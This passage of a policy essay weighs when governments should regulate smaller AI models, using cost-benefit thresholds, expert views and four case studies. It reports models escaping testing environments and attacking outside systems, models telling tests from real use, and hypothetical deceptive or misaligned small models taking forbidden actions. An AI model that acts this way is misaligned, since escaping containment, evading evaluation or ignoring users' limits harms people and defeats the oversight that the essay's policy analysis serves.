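| None | $150 million | $1 billion | 13% |
| Passing a law takes two more years after officials learn that it is needed | $150 million | $3 billion | 5% |
| Companies can recover half of their spending if the government repeals the rule | $75 million | $1 billion | 7% |
| The measure prevents only half of the harm | $150 million | $500 million | 23% |
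| A needless rule also makes companies abandon products worth $500 million | $650 million | $1 billion | 39% |

Companies sometimes abandon products because of regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper estimating that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave the market. Repealing a rule wouldn't necessarily bring such products back.

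The 13% line is easy to misuse. The $150 million is the assumed yearly cost of registering 5,000 smaller models, and registration would break even only if there were 7.5 events a year that each caused $1 billion in harm. Even if officials were certain of one such event a year, registration would not be worth adopting now or later. Handling incident reports would cost $6 million and avert $60 million of the harm from the same event, so the line for incident reporting would be about 9%.

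The rule also treats the choice as all or nothing. A government can instead adopt a cheap measure that prevents some harm and helps officials estimate p more accurately, then decide whether to go further. The formula leaves out the value of that information.

### Six conditions

The rule and its limits suggest that a problem is worth regulating now to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- The harm would be severe.
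- Nobody could undo most of it.
- It would spread faster than a legislature could respond.
- A known measure would prevent a good share of it.
- No existing law, and no cheaper one, would do the same job.
- The government could drop the measure later without wasting most of what people had spent on it.

A problem doesn't have to meet all six criteria. Very severe harm can justify a measure that only partly works, and a cheap measure needs less evidence than an expensive one. But if no measure would work, the problem's severity justifies research and better defences rather than a rule, which would only add costs.

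Legislating quickly enough is a serious difficulty with smaller models. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, and the narrower Senate Bill 53 came into force 15 months later. The best open-weight models match the leading closed ones after about six to eight months. If legislators began work only when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, people could probably download a similar model before the law took effect.

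Congress could be slower still. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that an AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that compulsory incident reporting to Congress could win that much support.

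States may act sooner. On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, widen incident reporting and order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). If "all AI companies" includes small ones, the standards could cover models far below the present threshold, depending on the bill.

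### Where the experts disagree

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, replies that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study the effects that are easiest to measure. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more proof as a way to delay regulation.

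They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they consider it a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports, which would supply the evidence. They answer the objection that such reports would lead to stricter rules by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

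Their argument is strongest for the frontier systems named in most of their 15 proposals. Some unnecessary paperwork is acceptable when a rule covers a few rich developers, but not when it covers 5,000 smaller models and costs $150 million a year. For those smaller models, their argument supports incident reporting much better than registration.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to relying on p. They argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence can't be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. This is a good objection to the rule when H is enormous and the line is a fraction of a percent, since nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below it. The objection is weaker for problems like fraud, which have a long record.

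In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They warn that restricting who can have powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. But they also want governments to collect more evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman support slower adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and a disaster does more damage if more of the economy has adopted it. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as the fear of disaster fades. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can even justify slower adoption. This result is theoretical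 and includes no estimate of how dangerous AI is.

These writers disagree less about gathering evidence than about what to do before it arrives and which mistakes would be hardest to correct. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that the economy will come to depend on a dangerous technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions will leave a few companies in control. Either could be right, depending on the model. Gradual adoption makes sense for AI agents in hospitals and banks, where a government can still slow their use. Resilience is the better approach to a criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model, because slowing adoption elsewhere would not stop him.

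Two years after Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, his office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and attacked outside systems. He now recommends stronger powers than the bill contained. In this case, the evidence came before any catastrophe. Waiting could turn out worse with a contagious disease, because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophic outbreak.

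### Middle courses

Senate Bill 53 already takes an evidence-first approach to the largest models. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball proposes making similar transparency rules national and having private organisations inspect the biggest developers to check their safety claims. The inspections wouldn't cover small developers. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, rejects a licensing agency because he thinks one body could hardly understand every risk of such a general technology and would have too much power over it.

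Collecting evidence prevents little harm until someone acts on it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly risk summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that hides the important information. Test results can also mislead officials because, according to the International AI Safety Report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Legislators could reduce the risk of inaction by stating in advance which findings would lead to which duties.

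A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only when a public agency confirms that some model has a specified capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. This would avoid the 15 months that California needed. If the first such model was closed, the government would have about half a year to apply the rule before people could download an equivalent.

The trigger for regulation is hard to write. Developers will dispute whether a model has met a vague trigger, and a precise one may describe a test that no longer matches the danger. Experts haven't agreed on a suitable test in biology. The first model with a dangerous ability could also be a small specialised one that nobody has tested.

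If a needless rule costs $150 million a year and expires after two years, it will cost at most $300 million before legislators have to vote again. Expiry dates fit Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. But companies can't recover their set-up costs, and some will put off complying in the hope that the rule lapses. Legislators may also let a useful rule expire because they are busy with something else.

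Officials learn little about rare events from a trial period. If a kind of disaster happens once every ten years on average, there is about an 80% chance that none will happen during a two-year trial, even if the rule does nothing. Legislators could easily mistake the absence of disasters for evidence that the danger was imaginary or that the rule had worked.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides in the debate over AI regulation, jointly propose "automatability triggers" in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI. Under this proposal, a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This would lower K and help small companies in particular.

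Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models without authorisation. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of compute to train and that either made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. The bill would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. These numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

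Training a model with about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, so the example would exempt nearly every model below the EU's upper threshold. The genetic model Evo 2 would have cost about $1.5 million to train at the same price per FLOP. Legislators could remove the cost test, but then the accuracy of the test for dangerous models would matter more. If 5 of 5,000 models were dangerous, a test that misclassified 1% of each group would catch about 5 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones, at a cost of up to $50 million.

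O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous ability could appear before AI can do the compliance work, in which case the rule would start too late. Officials would also find it hard to measure how much an AI tool saves a company. AI would not remove some burdens, such as a compulsory waiting period or tests that need human experts. And a malicious developer could use an automated pathogen test to train a model, rewarding it for scoring as more dangerous.

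Such a trigger would achieve little for a duty to report incidents. The reports in the earlier example cost developers only $1 million a year in total, so automation would save at most that much, and officials would receive no reports until the trigger was met.

### Four problems

The table applies the six conditions to four problems involving smaller models.

| Condition | Sexual imagery from small image models | Cyberattacks with open-weight models | Specialised biological models | Misaligned behaviour in small unpublished models |
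|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Yes, and it is happening | Possible | Possibly extreme, but very uncertain | Unlikely at present |
| Irreversible | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if a disease spreads | Rarely; the developer can delete the model |
| Faster than legislation | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No sign of it |
| A measure that would work | Bans on supply and use, in part | Faster software repairs; limits on models much less so | DNA screening; perhaps a small register | Incident reports; a register hardly at all |
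| No cheaper law that does the job | Criminal law covers some of it | Hacking is already illegal, but the law doesn't repair software | Few duties cover these models | Liability covers most of it |
| Reversible cost | Mostly | Repairs are useful in any case | Mostly | Not for a large register |
| Best course | Act now | Act now on defences and gather evidence on models | Gather evidence now | Wait |

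Officials no longer need to estimate p for sexual imagery, because the harm is well documented. The International AI Safety Report notes that systematic data on the extent of the harm are still limited, but a better count wouldn't change the decision. While governments wait, offenders make more images that nobody can fully remove.

The right measure is a ban like the EU's on supplying and using these tools. The maker of a general image generator would mainly have to add safeguards, and it could remove many of them if the rule changed. A register of image models would cost more and be less effective, since an offender could keep using a model he already had.

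Criminals and groups linked to governments already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the International AI Safety Report. Much of the evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can't see attacks that use open-weight models. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Governments should pay for faster fixes to software flaws now. Attackers also exploit these flaws without AI, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if open-weight models turned out to add little risk. Limiting the release of these models would take useful tools from researchers and businesses, and it wouldn't affect existing copies or foreign developers. Before imposing a limit, officials should find out how often attackers use open-weight models, for example by having investigators record any model files they recover. Meanwhile, legislators could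 prepare rules that would apply to future releases that reach a specified level of capability.

The register of 200 specialised biological models in the earlier example cost $9 million a year. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the register would prevent 2% of that damage, acting now is justified if the chance of disaster is above a threshold of less than half a percent. If the register would prevent only 0.2%, the threshold is about 4%. Nobody knows whether the true chance is above either threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully here.

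A small register is still reasonable because it is cheap and easy to abolish, and it would probably give officials information they lack. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new general-purpose models without proof of danger, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological or chemical weapons. Those companies could change their safeguards later, but a developer can't do so after publishing a specialised model's parameters, so officials need to know about the riskiest of these models before release.

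Limits on releasing biological models should wait until experts agree on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a useful one. Without such tests, a limit would mostly stop medical research. DNA screening doesn't depend on these tests, so it doesn't have to wait.

**Misaligned small models.** A company that finds its small unpublished model behaving badly can usually delete it. If all such models together caused $10 million of harm a year, a $150 million register couldn't pay for itself even by preventing every incident. Existing liability law and a simple duty to report incidents would deal with the exceptions, such as a deliberately deceptive version of a large open-weight model that escaped from a laboratory.

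Officials should decide in advance what evidence would lead them to stop waiting and regulate. One sign would be a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP breaking out of a test environment without being told to. Another would be a series of reports of small models taking damaging actions that their users had forbidden. Neither would appear in official records unless developers below the threshold had to report incidents, so the reporting requirement has to come before any other rules.
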